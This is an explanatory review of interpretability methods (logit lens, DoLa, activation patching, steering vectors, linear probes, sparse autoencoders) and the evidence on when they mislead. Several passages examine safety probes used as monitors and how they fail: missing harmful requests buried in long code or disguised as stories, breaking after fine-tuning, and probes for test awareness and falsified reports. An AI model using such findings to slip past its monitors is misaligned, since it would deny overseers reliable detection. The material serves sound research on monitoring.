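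The GPT-2 post also describes a false success. With only the largest 1% of the entries in Jₗ kept, the Jacobian lens appeared to perform better in 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens that ignores the input can still score well.

### DoLa, a method that depends on the logit lens

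Other methods build on the logit lens, so they share its assumptions. DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues published in 2024, uses it to make a model's answers more factual. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge enters the prediction gradually in later layers, so a true answer should gain more probability on the way up than a common misconception. For each new token, it finds the earlier layer P whose lens prediction differs most from the final one. It then scores every reasonably likely token x by

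score(x) = log [q_final(x) / q_P(x)]

where q is the probability at each layer. Suppose the final layer gives a misconception 0.5 and the truth 0.3, while layer P gives them 0.4 and 0.05. The ratios are 1.25 and 6, so DoLa prefers the truth. If layer P gave both 0.001, the ratios would be 500 and 300, and the misconception would still win.

Chuang and colleagues reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from seven families on two benchmarks. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model ranks the correct option first. FACTOR tests whether a model prefers a factually correct continuation of a news text. The team tried several settings for each model and reported the best.

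| Model | TruthfulQA MC1, without → with DoLa | FACTOR accuracy, without → with DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 → 0.32 | 58% → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 → 0.26 | 51% → 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 → 0.29 | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 76% → 76% |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 76% → 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 → 0.25 | 67% → 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 → 0.37 | 69% → 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 → 0.34 | 83% → 82% |
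| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 → 0.35 | 85% → 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 → 0.39 | 82% → 82% |

Only Llama 1 improved on both benchmarks by more than about a point, and part of its published gain came from the original evaluation treating DoLa's scores as log-probabilities without normalising them. On a second TruthfulQA measure, MC2, Llama 1 scored 0.41 without DoLa, 0.64 with DoLa's unnormalised scores, and 0.52 when Da Silva and colleagues normalised them.

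The team then used the logit lens to follow the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stayed low and then rose at the same layer, as in the second case of the example above, so an early layer offers little to contrast with. They suspected that a second stage of pretraining, now common, caused this late rise. But a published intermediate version of OLMo already showed it after 100 billion tokens of training, early in the first stage. In Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, the lens gave the top token a probability of nearly 1 in early layers. Da Silva and colleagues do not claim to have established why the models differ.

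### From activation patching to function and task vectors

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects a behaviour. Suppose a prompt gives correct English–Spanish pairs, such as "dog → perro" and "cat → gato", and then asks for the translation of a new word. A second prompt contains the same words but shuffles the answers, so that "dog" goes with "gato". The researcher runs the model on the correct prompt and saves one activation, then runs it on the shuffled prompt and puts the saved activation in the same place. The result is often a fraction:

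recovery = (patched score − shuffled score) / (correct score − shuffled score)

A recovery of 1 means that this one activation restored the whole difference, and 0 means that it had no effect.

Function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024, use patching to extract a task from a set of examples:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts and average the output of each attention head.
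2. Insert each average into shuffled prompts, and rank the heads by how much they restore the right answer.
3. Add together the averages of the top n heads to get a vector v.
4. Run the model on a new word with no examples, and add v to the residual stream at one layer: h ← h + λv, where λ sets the strength.

If the model now translates the word, the vector has replaced the examples. The method assumes that a small number of heads carry the information about the task and that adding their summed output at some layer will make the model perform it. The task vector method of Hendel and colleagues (2023) does not require finding these heads. The researcher takes the whole activation at one layer from a prompt with examples and uses it to replace the activation at the same layer in a prompt without them.

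The original studies of both methods covered only a few models. Da Silva and colleagues tried them on 11 tasks, such as antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation, using up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each steered model with the same model given five examples. The table shows the share of model–task combinations in which steering reached at least a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

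| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These are best-case figures, because the team searched all layers and, for function vectors, up to eight values each of n and λ, then kept the best result. A researcher who tried function vectors with default settings on a new model and task would more often than not get less than half the accuracy that five examples give.

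Some failures contradict the assumption that a few heads carry the task. For capital cities in Mistral v0.3 7B, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation out of English needed more heads than translation into it. The best layer varied by model, and some models did not respond at any layer.

Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern in the models' designs that explained the differences. They looked at features including the number of layers and heads, the type of attention, the activation function and the vocabulary size. A researcher therefore could not have used developers' published specifications to predict which models these methods suit. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the methods rest on false assumptions about how widely transformers share internal mechanisms. Their explanations for particular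 models, such as the amount and quality of training data, remain untested.

### Vectors that steer without recreating the model's own state

Even a successful vector may not work the way its name suggests. If a function vector gives the model a task, it should resemble the change that real examples produce. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this on a Qwen model changing verbs from present to past tense and a Llama model translating English into Spanish. They chose settings in which steering worked well, then evaluated each model on 64 new prompts.

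They started from shuffled prompts and measured how far each intervention moved the model towards the right answer. An effect of 1 equals the gain from inserting the correct prompt's activations at the prompt's last token, in the chosen layer and every later one. They also tried four directions with the same length (norm) as the function vector. One was random, one was another task's function vector, and two came from the difference between the correct and shuffled activations, either for the same prompt or averaged over other prompts.

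| Intervention at one layer | Effect in Qwen | Effect in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the correct prompt's activation | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add a random direction of equal norm | 0.175 | between −0.316 and 0.085 |
| Add one of the three other directions of equal norm | 0.612 to 0.665 | between −0.316 and 0.085 |

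The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At the natural length they had almost no effect, so they were not restoring the state that real examples produce at that point.

The equal-norm controls gave different results in the two models. Llama responded to the translation vector and to none of the alternatives, so the vector's direction mattered. In Qwen, the three structured alternatives worked at least as well as the function vector. Two of them come from the past-tense prompts, so their success is not surprising. But the third was another task's vector, so the effect in Qwen is not evidence that the function vector carries the past-tense task. The study tested each model on a single, different task, so the contrast could be due to either the model or the task.

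For comparison, Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to write down the state of a simple puzzle after each move. When they changed the model's internal record of the current state, it usually applied the next move to the changed state. This happened 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, but only about 2% of the time with random edits of the same kind. The outcome also changed correctly when they changed the move. This is much stronger evidence that an edit altered something the model computes with, because an edit that only pushed the model towards a fixed answer would give the same result whatever the next move was.

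A lens may not reveal what a vector is doing. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied vectors for 12 tasks on six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, 72 combinations in all. Each vector was the average activation with examples minus the average without them, a simpler construction than Todd's. Nadaf tested whether steering with each vector produced the right answer more than 10% of the time, and whether the logit lens, applied to the unsteered model, placed the right answer among its top ten words more than 10% of the time at any layer.

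Nadaf expected to find cases where the lens worked and steering failed. There were only three, compared with ten where steering worked and the lens found nothing. Even the vectors with over 90% accuracy gave incoherent lists of words when Nadaf converted them into vocabulary scores.

A different coding could explain such gaps, so Nadaf repeated the test with a form of the tuned lens. It closed only one of the 14 gaps in that check. This version could rescale and shift each number in the activation but could not mix the numbers together, so it could not have undone a rotation like the one in the cat-and-dog example. A more flexible decoder, a small neural network, recovered the answer in five of the ten original cases, but no decoder that Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five.

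This limits the use of lenses to detect steering. In Mistral models, adding a steering vector often made the answer readable at intermediate layers. In Llama and Gemma models, on tasks where the lens had found nothing before steering, it still found almost nothing afterwards, even though the steering was equally successful. A monitor tested only on Mistral could look reliable but miss the same intervention in Llama.

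### How patching can mislead

Patching and switching off components can make a component look more or less important than it is. The compensation that Hu and colleagues describe can hide an important component. For example, if a head normally adds 3 points to the correct answer's score, and a later head adds 2 extra points whenever the first is missing, removing the first lowers the score by only 1. Wang and colleagues found such backup heads in GPT-2 small in 2022, while studying how it predicts which name comes next in a sentence. Removing both heads would reveal the dependence, but the researcher has to know which heads to pair.

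For a similar reason, a null result from a single patch is weak evidence. When Shih and colleagues inserted the correct activation at one layer, it had almost no effect, but inserting the correct activations at that layer and all later ones produced the right answer on all 64 prompts. The information may have been in other token positions, or later layers may have built it from several sources.

The opposite error can occur when researchers patch only one direction within an activation. For example, a network might turn an input x into three hidden numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and compute its output as y = 2h₂ + h₃. Here h₁ contains x but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. The output comes entirely from h₃, so it equals x.

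We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first and second numbers. The difference between the two activations is (4, 0, 4), and its component along that direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the original (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, although the direction leaves out the third number, the only one the network normally uses.

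Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion and reported examples in real language models. The patch takes information from a part of the activation that has no effect and uses it to activate a normally dormant pathway. Nadaf cites this result as closely related to the gap between steering and decoding.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the examples in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Both sides accept that the arithmetic is possible but disagree about when it makes an explanation wrong. A researcher can check for it by separately patching the part of the direction that later weights use and the part they do not. In the example, neither part alone changes the output, which shows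 that the combined effect did not come from the network's usual route.

### Predicting where steering will work

Published specifications did not predict success, so researchers have looked for measurements that do. The best candidate so far is the model's accuracy on the task without examples or steering. In Nadaf's study, this accuracy correlated with steering accuracy at between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the model. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has.

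Part of this correlation is automatic, because a model that answers 60% of questions correctly without steering will probably have high steered accuracy even if the vector adds little. Steering did raise average accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points, so the vectors had an effect, but it would be fairer to test whether initial accuracy predicts the size of the gain.

The type of task was a poor predictor of whether steering would work. Before the experiments, Nadaf predicted that vectors for capitalising a word would almost always fail, with at most 5% accuracy. Their accuracy was 41% to 87% in the Llama and Gemma models and only 3% to 9% in Mistral. For naming the category that a word belongs to, such as "animal" for "dog", accuracy was 90% in the base version of Gemma and 9% in that of Llama. Instruction tuning raised average steering accuracy in all three families, by 21 points in Llama,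 9 in Gemma and 7 in Mistral. Da Silva and colleagues also found that function vectors worked better after instruction tuning, but task vectors worked worse. Task vectors worked better in larger models, and worked reasonably well in all seven models they tested that had at least 13 billion parameters.

The angle between the vectors built from two phrasings of a task also barely predicts whether one phrasing's vector will work on the other. Across 4,032 pairs of phrasings, it explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the variation in accuracy beyond what the task itself explained. An earlier study with three tasks had reported a correlation of −0.57, but this disappeared with twelve tasks. Success on the original phrasing was a better predictor. For the best tasks in the base version of Llama, accuracy fell by less than 10 points on new phrasings.

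These measurements predict whether a vector will change the output, not whether it encodes the task. Past-tense conversion was among the easiest tasks to steer in Nadaf's study, with 82% to 98% accuracy on every model. But when Shih and colleagues tested a Qwen model on the same task, a vector made for something else worked just as well.

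## Probes that miss what is there or read what is not used

Patching and steering change a model's activations, while a probe only reads them. A linear probe turns an activation h into a probability for each possible label:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

Training adjusts the matrix A and the list b but not the model. With two labels, the probe needs only one direction, w. It computes w · h + b and flags the input if the result is above a threshold. Because a linear probe can only weight and add the numbers in h, researchers expect it to find information already in h rather than compute that information itself.

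Researchers use probes to support three different claims about a property. It is present in an activation if the activation changes consistently when the property changes. It is readable if a probe trained on some inputs can predict it on new ones. The model uses the property if changing the part of the activation that carries it changes the output. A probe's accuracy measures only readability, but papers often treat a successful probe as evidence of use and a failed one as evidence of absence.

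### Control tasks

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that assign each word one of 45 grammatical labels, such as noun or verb. They also created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45. If "dog" draws label 17, it has label 17 in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

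They tested the probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the largest could memorise nearly everything. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because the identity of each word is easier to read there.

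*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unnatural and reward pure memorisation, because they give each word one fixed label, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random labels. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations may help a probe fit random labels, because they encode which word is present.

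A control is more useful when it targets a shortcut the probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning would restore the right answer when patched in. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

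Shuffling the labels can also show how much of a score comes from their statistics. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted human ratings of words from the input vectors of BERT, an early transformer. The correlation was 0.74 with the real ratings, 0.30 with shuffled ratings, and 0.01 with random noise in place of the ratings.

### A digit that a standard probe cannot find

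None of these controls addresses a probe that fails. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) tested whether failure means that the information is missing. The study used ten versions of each school maths question, differing only in the last digit of one number. It recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, in two standard Qwen2.5 transformers and two versions of Ouro, a looped model.

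A standard probe is applied to one prompt at a time and has to work on kinds of question it was not trained on. The minimal-pair probe is applied to the same activations after the researcher subtracts the average of the ten copies. Suppose one number in the activation equals a context part plus 0.1 times the digit, and the context part varies between −10 and 10 across questions. A value of 3.4 could then come from any digit. The ten copies of one question share the same context part. If it is 3.0, their values run from 3.0 to 3.9, and subtracting their average isolates the digit's effect.

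The table gives the share of digits that each probe read correctly, where guessing gives 0.10.

| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe | Best single-prompt probe after 5,249 questions | Best single-prompt probe after 45,249 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 | not tested |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 on average | 0.14–0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 on average | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 | not tested |
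| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 on average | 0.13–0.27 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The 0.52 comes from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and no other layer exceeded 0.29. The digit is therefore present in all four models, even where a standard probe does little better than guessing. On bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", where only the numbers vary, a standard probe read both final digits from Ouro at 0.96 or above, so it is varied context that hides the digit from the standard probe. The minimal-pair probe cannot replace a monitor, because it cannot decode a new prompt without the other copies of the question.

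The experiment also gives reason to doubt successful probes. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a park with 43 red benches, and varied either the number or the colour. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe scored 0.96–1.00 on the number and 0.99–1.00 on the colour. If any input token can leave a trace at this position, a probe that recovers a sum there may be computing it from traces of the numbers in the question.

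### Readable but not used

The same study found information that could be read at a position where the model did not use it. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", a prompt that never names the country the model needs to identify. At the last token of the prompt, a simple classifier identified the country with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards. Yet when Shalev Merin replaced the whole activation there with one from a prompt about a city in another country, the answer almost never changed, at any layer tested up to 20. At the city's token, the same replacement at layers 4 to 12 produced the other country's capital in 82–84% of prompts. The classifier's accuracy at that token was only 54% at layer 4, so accuracy was a poor guide to where the model used the country.

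*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both problems in vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the tokens covering the objects affected the model's count, although probes could not read the count well from those tokens. In the last layers, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but changing the activations there did not affect the model's count.

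A common way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to remove the probe's direction and measure how the model's performance changes. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test in 2021. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applied a finer version to a true/false probe on Gemma 2 9B. It used a sparse autoencoder to divide the probe's direction into features, then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and by their effect on the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%, so the probe's weights alone could not identify which features mattered to the model. Switching off features that ranked highly on both changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

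### Five questions about a computed value

These problems combine when a researcher wants to know whether a model computes an intermediate value that it never writes, such as a + b on the way to a + b − c. Shalev Merin proposes varying the inputs together, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, and asking five questions:

1. Is the value more than copies of the inputs? If an activation holds only separate traces, f(a) + g(b), a linear probe on it can do no better than a linear probe given the digits directly. The accuracy of that second probe is the copy ceiling, and the inputs count as "combined" only if the first probe exceeds it.
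2. Does the value follow the operation? The researcher swaps addition for subtraction in otherwise identical problems and checks whether the activation changes from a + b to a − b.
3. Is it more than generic mixing? A network can blend its inputs in ways that make many combinations readable. Synthetic data with such blending, but no a + b term, sets the bar for the previous question.
4. Does it rank first among all combinations of the inputs? This is for description only and does not affect the verdict.
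5. Does the model use it? The researcher replaces the directions that carry the value with those from another problem, a step called a clamp, after removing any overlap with the directions that carry the copied digit. A random set of directions is the negative control and the whole activation is the positive control.

For the second question, the researcher removes the copies from the activations and measures the share of the remaining variance that each combination explains:

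D₊ = share(a + b) − share(a − b), on addition problems

D₋ = share(a − b) − share(a + b), on subtraction problems

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

If a model simply favours sums, D₊ rises and D₋ falls by the same amount, so the preference cancels out. N is the average share of the combination that each problem needs. The largest I/N across 420 synthetic data sets was 0.19, which Shalev Merin multiplied by 1.5 and rounded up to set a threshold of 0.30. A value "follows" the operation if I/N reaches this threshold, both D values are positive and the confidence interval for I is above zero.

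A result between the thresholds for yes and no is "unclear". For the clamp, "used" requires an effect at least 10 percentage points above that of random directions, with an interval above zero. "Not used" requires the top of the interval to be below 2 points. A result is "unscorable" if the model is too inaccurate at the task or the positive control fails. In one arithmetic test, the clamp result was unscorable because replacing the whole activation at the last prompt token had no effect, so clamping there could not have detected anything.

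### A test that failed its own control

Shalev Merin tried each test on cases with known answers. In one, Qwen2.5-7B solved problems by writing a short chain such as "b = 5, a = 6". Clamping b to its value from another problem, just before the model wrote it, made the model write that value in 61% of pairs, while clamping random directions never did. This case was easy because b was the next token. In the harder capital-city task, the clamp changed the answer in 79% of pairs at the city's token and in none at the last token, which matched the results of patching whole activations. The clamp also detected an unwritten value used eight tokens later in all five small transformers trained for the purpose, and gave no false alarms in five others whose task did not need the value.

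The original test for the second question, which compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variance, failed. One token before Qwen wrote b, the test gave I = 0.017, below the threshold of 0.05. Qwen then wrote b correctly in 91% of prompts, so the test had missed a value that was certainly there. At that position, a probe could read even random functions of the two digits with 0.99–1.00 accuracy, so a + b could not score noticeably higher.

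The version based on variance passed new controls in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. It gave no false positives in 420 new synthetic data sets and one in a further 270. A planned control in Qwen2.5-1.5B could not be scored because the model's accuracy was 78%, below the required 80%, and Shalev Merin chose Mistral as a replacement after seeing this. In the small transformers, the test gave "follows" wherever the value was present, whether or not the model used it. It gave "unclear" three tokens before Qwen wrote b, so an "unclear" verdict is not evidence that the value is absent.

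### What remains unresolved for Ouro

For Ouro-1.4B, the study used problems such as "Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13", and read the activation just before the last digit of the answer. On addition problems, a + b explained 0.006 of the remaining variance and a − b explained 0.004. On subtraction problems, a + b explained 0.001 and a − b explained 0.008. This gives D₊ = 0.002, D₋ = 0.007, I = 0.0045 and N = 0.007. The ratio is about 0.64 from these rounded figures (0.63 in the paper). The value therefore follows the operation, but it accounts for less than 1% of the remaining variance.

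This does not establish that Ouro adds first and subtracts afterwards. The answer is a + b − c, so adding c to it gives a + b. A model that had worked out the answer some other way and still represented c would produce the same probe results, and no choice of probe label can distinguish these explanations.

It is also an open question whether Ouro uses the value. Clamping a + b changed the digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for clamping random directions and 91% for clamping the answer itself. Under the rule fixed in advance, the value counts as "not used", because clamping a − b had at least as much effect. But the comparison with a − b later proved weak in the small transformers, even for a value they did use. If a + b is compared only with random directions, the verdict is "unclear".

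Shalev Merin also looked for a running total at the end of the sentence that gives b, before the model has read c. The result was again "unclear". The test would probably have detected a total as strong as the later signal, but it could have missed a weaker one.

Replacing whole activations gave clearer evidence than probing when Shalev Merin re-tested Kudo and colleagues' conclusion that models compute intermediate answers only while writing out their reasoning. When Qwen2.5-7B answered directly, a standard probe scored up to 0.58 at reading the intermediate answer from the last prompt token. To test whether the model had already computed this answer and was carrying it forward, Merin replaced the activations in every layer at all five positions between the intermediate answer's equation and the token before the final answer. The model then gave the answer expected from a carried value in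 only 0.2–0.3% of pairs, compared with 88–90% when Merin replaced an input's own token. The result fits Kudo and colleagues' conclusion for the intermediate answer, but a variant with different final answers gave 8%, so the model may weakly carry the final answer.

### Probes on new data

Companies use probes as monitors because they take little compute, but a monitor has to work on inputs unlike its training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models to separate harmful from harmless requests. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same data sets, but the probes detected only 0% to 43% of harmful requests from two other collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data. The team also rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones of the same form, turning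 "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these as harmful. Rephrasing them removed most of the false alarms, so the probes had largely learned how harmful requests are worded.

A probe that works on short prompts can fail on long ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens. It missed 13.7% of short requests for help with cyberattacks, but 99.1% of those placed among large amounts of code. If 100 tokens score +10 and 900,000 score −1, the average is still almost −1. The team's preferred design takes the highest average over any ten-token window. It missed 8.6% of short requests and 3.0% of long ones without training on long prompts, but 42% of requests that another model had disguised as stories. Taking a maximum can also cause false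 alarms. One variant caught every long request for help with an attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers are, using training data that was less and less like the test data. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 is ideal and 0 is chance. The method in the last column needs no training and uses the probability that the model gave its own answer.

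| Training data | Middle-layer probe, long answers | Middle-layer probe, short answers | Last-layer probe, short answers | Model's own probability, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data set | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Range of other data sets, including the same task | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other data set, same task | 0.07 | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several data sets, different task | 0.12 | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
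| One data set, different task | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe beat the model's own probability only when the training and test data came from the same data set. On long answers, the model's own probability scored −0.01, no better than chance. The probe scored higher in every setting, but never above 0.12 once the training data changed. Probes retrained on the new data worked again, so the information was still present in a different form. The size of the drop depends partly on how researchers grade the answers. With a language model as the judge, the same probe's score on short answers fell from 0.68 to 0.45 in the last setting.

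A probe's score can also fall because the new data contain less information about the target, even if the model represents the target just as well. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a probe whose R², the share of variation it explains, fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on shifted data. The two scores alone are not enough to tell whether the representation got worse or the data became less informative. Some probes still work on shifted data. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe for errors in matching names to facts kept its advantage over the model's own confidence in all six models tested, after changes to the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of competing information. Those tests changed one thing at a time, which is a milder shift than a new task.

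The wording of a probe's training prompts can also determine its result. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined probes for whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers build these probes from the average difference between activations on prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël tried 36 pairs of wordings on the same tasks in four sizes of Qwen2.5. Depending on the pair, the correlation between the probe's score and model size ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, and the opposite findings of two published studies both fell within this range. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Averaging over many wordings would make the comparison between models more reliable, while adding test items would barely help.

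A probe with a high AUC can still be a weak monitor, because AUC averages over all thresholds. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 57% of cases when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 19% when it was set to give them on 1%.

### Probes on a new version of the model

Developers also update models without updating the monitor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-related properties on two models, then tested the same probes after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, reduced the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning with small sets of added weights reduced it by that much in 43–54% of cases, and in 14% the AUC ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

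Across all updates, probes for personal information had such a drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from similar-sounding safe ones. Retraining a probe on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC, so fine-tuning had moved the information without erasing it. Duan also used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but finding out that a probe has failed still requires measuring it again.

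Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, got a more encouraging result with probes for harmful requests. Tsatsos trained the probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to chat versions and to versions trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC changed by only −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from outside the training set. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, and Duan used the same set for the most stable of the four probes. Tsatsos also selected the best layer for each model, while Duan tested six fixed layers.

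A probe can be poor even if its AUC is stable. The probes Tsatsos tested flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. On the outside prompts, they beat a text-only classifier by as little as 0.03 AUC for some models.

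## Sparse autoencoders that score well without finding the model's features

Unlike a probe, which looks for a property the researcher chose in advance, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so some of the directions it finds may represent concepts nobody thought to look for. But researchers usually have no known correct features to check these directions against, so they rely on indirect scores. Several of these scores stay high even when part of the SAE, or the whole model under study, is random.

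### Superposition

Many of a network's neurons, here meaning the numbers in the middle of an MLP, are polysemantic, which means they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in Inception v1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemanticity is the standard reason for studying something other than neurons, even though they are the obvious parts of a network to study (Anthropic, 2023).

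Superposition is the best-known explanation. It holds that a model represents more features than it has numbers to store them in, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. An activation x is then a weighted sum of feature directions,

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where m is larger than the count of numbers in x, and most of the weights are zero for any one input.

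For example, an activation x with only two numbers can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The network reads each feature by taking the dot product of x with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only f₁ is active, with weight 1, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If f₁ and f₂ are both active with weight 1, x is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each active feature appears at half its strength. The scheme works well only when few features are active at once.

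Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. A model could store two features in two neurons, along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons. Rotating the activations would separate the features perfectly.

### How an SAE works

An SAE tries to recover the directions and weights from activations alone. It has an encoder, which computes how active each of its units is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

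z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one unit's direction, and f keeps most entries of z at zero. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, a typical SAE has 73,728 units, of which perhaps 160 are active on a given token. The classic training loss is the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

so the SAE pays for reconstruction errors and for using its units. Newer designs keep z sparse in other ways. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each unit, TopK keeps the k highest-scoring units for each activation, and BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a whole batch.

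Neither part of the loss measures whether the SAE's units match the features the model uses. Suppose "red" and "square" are two features at right angles, and both are active with weight 1. An SAE with a unit for each has a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single "red square" unit, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the activation equally well and has a penalty of only 1.41λ. If red squares are common in the data, training favours the merged unit, whether or not the model represents "red square" as a single feature.

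### The usual scores

Researchers most often report four scores. The last column gives the score of an SAE that has learned nothing useful.

| Score | How researchers compute it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 minus the squared reconstruction error, divided by the variance of the activations | 0 |
| Automatic explanation | One language model describes a unit from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to guess which of 100 new texts activate it | 0.5 |
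| Sparse probing | A probe predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the one unit that best tracks it | 0.5 |
| Causal editing | The researcher transfers some units' values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks that the model changes the country but not the language | 0.5 |

The causal editing score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.5 overall.

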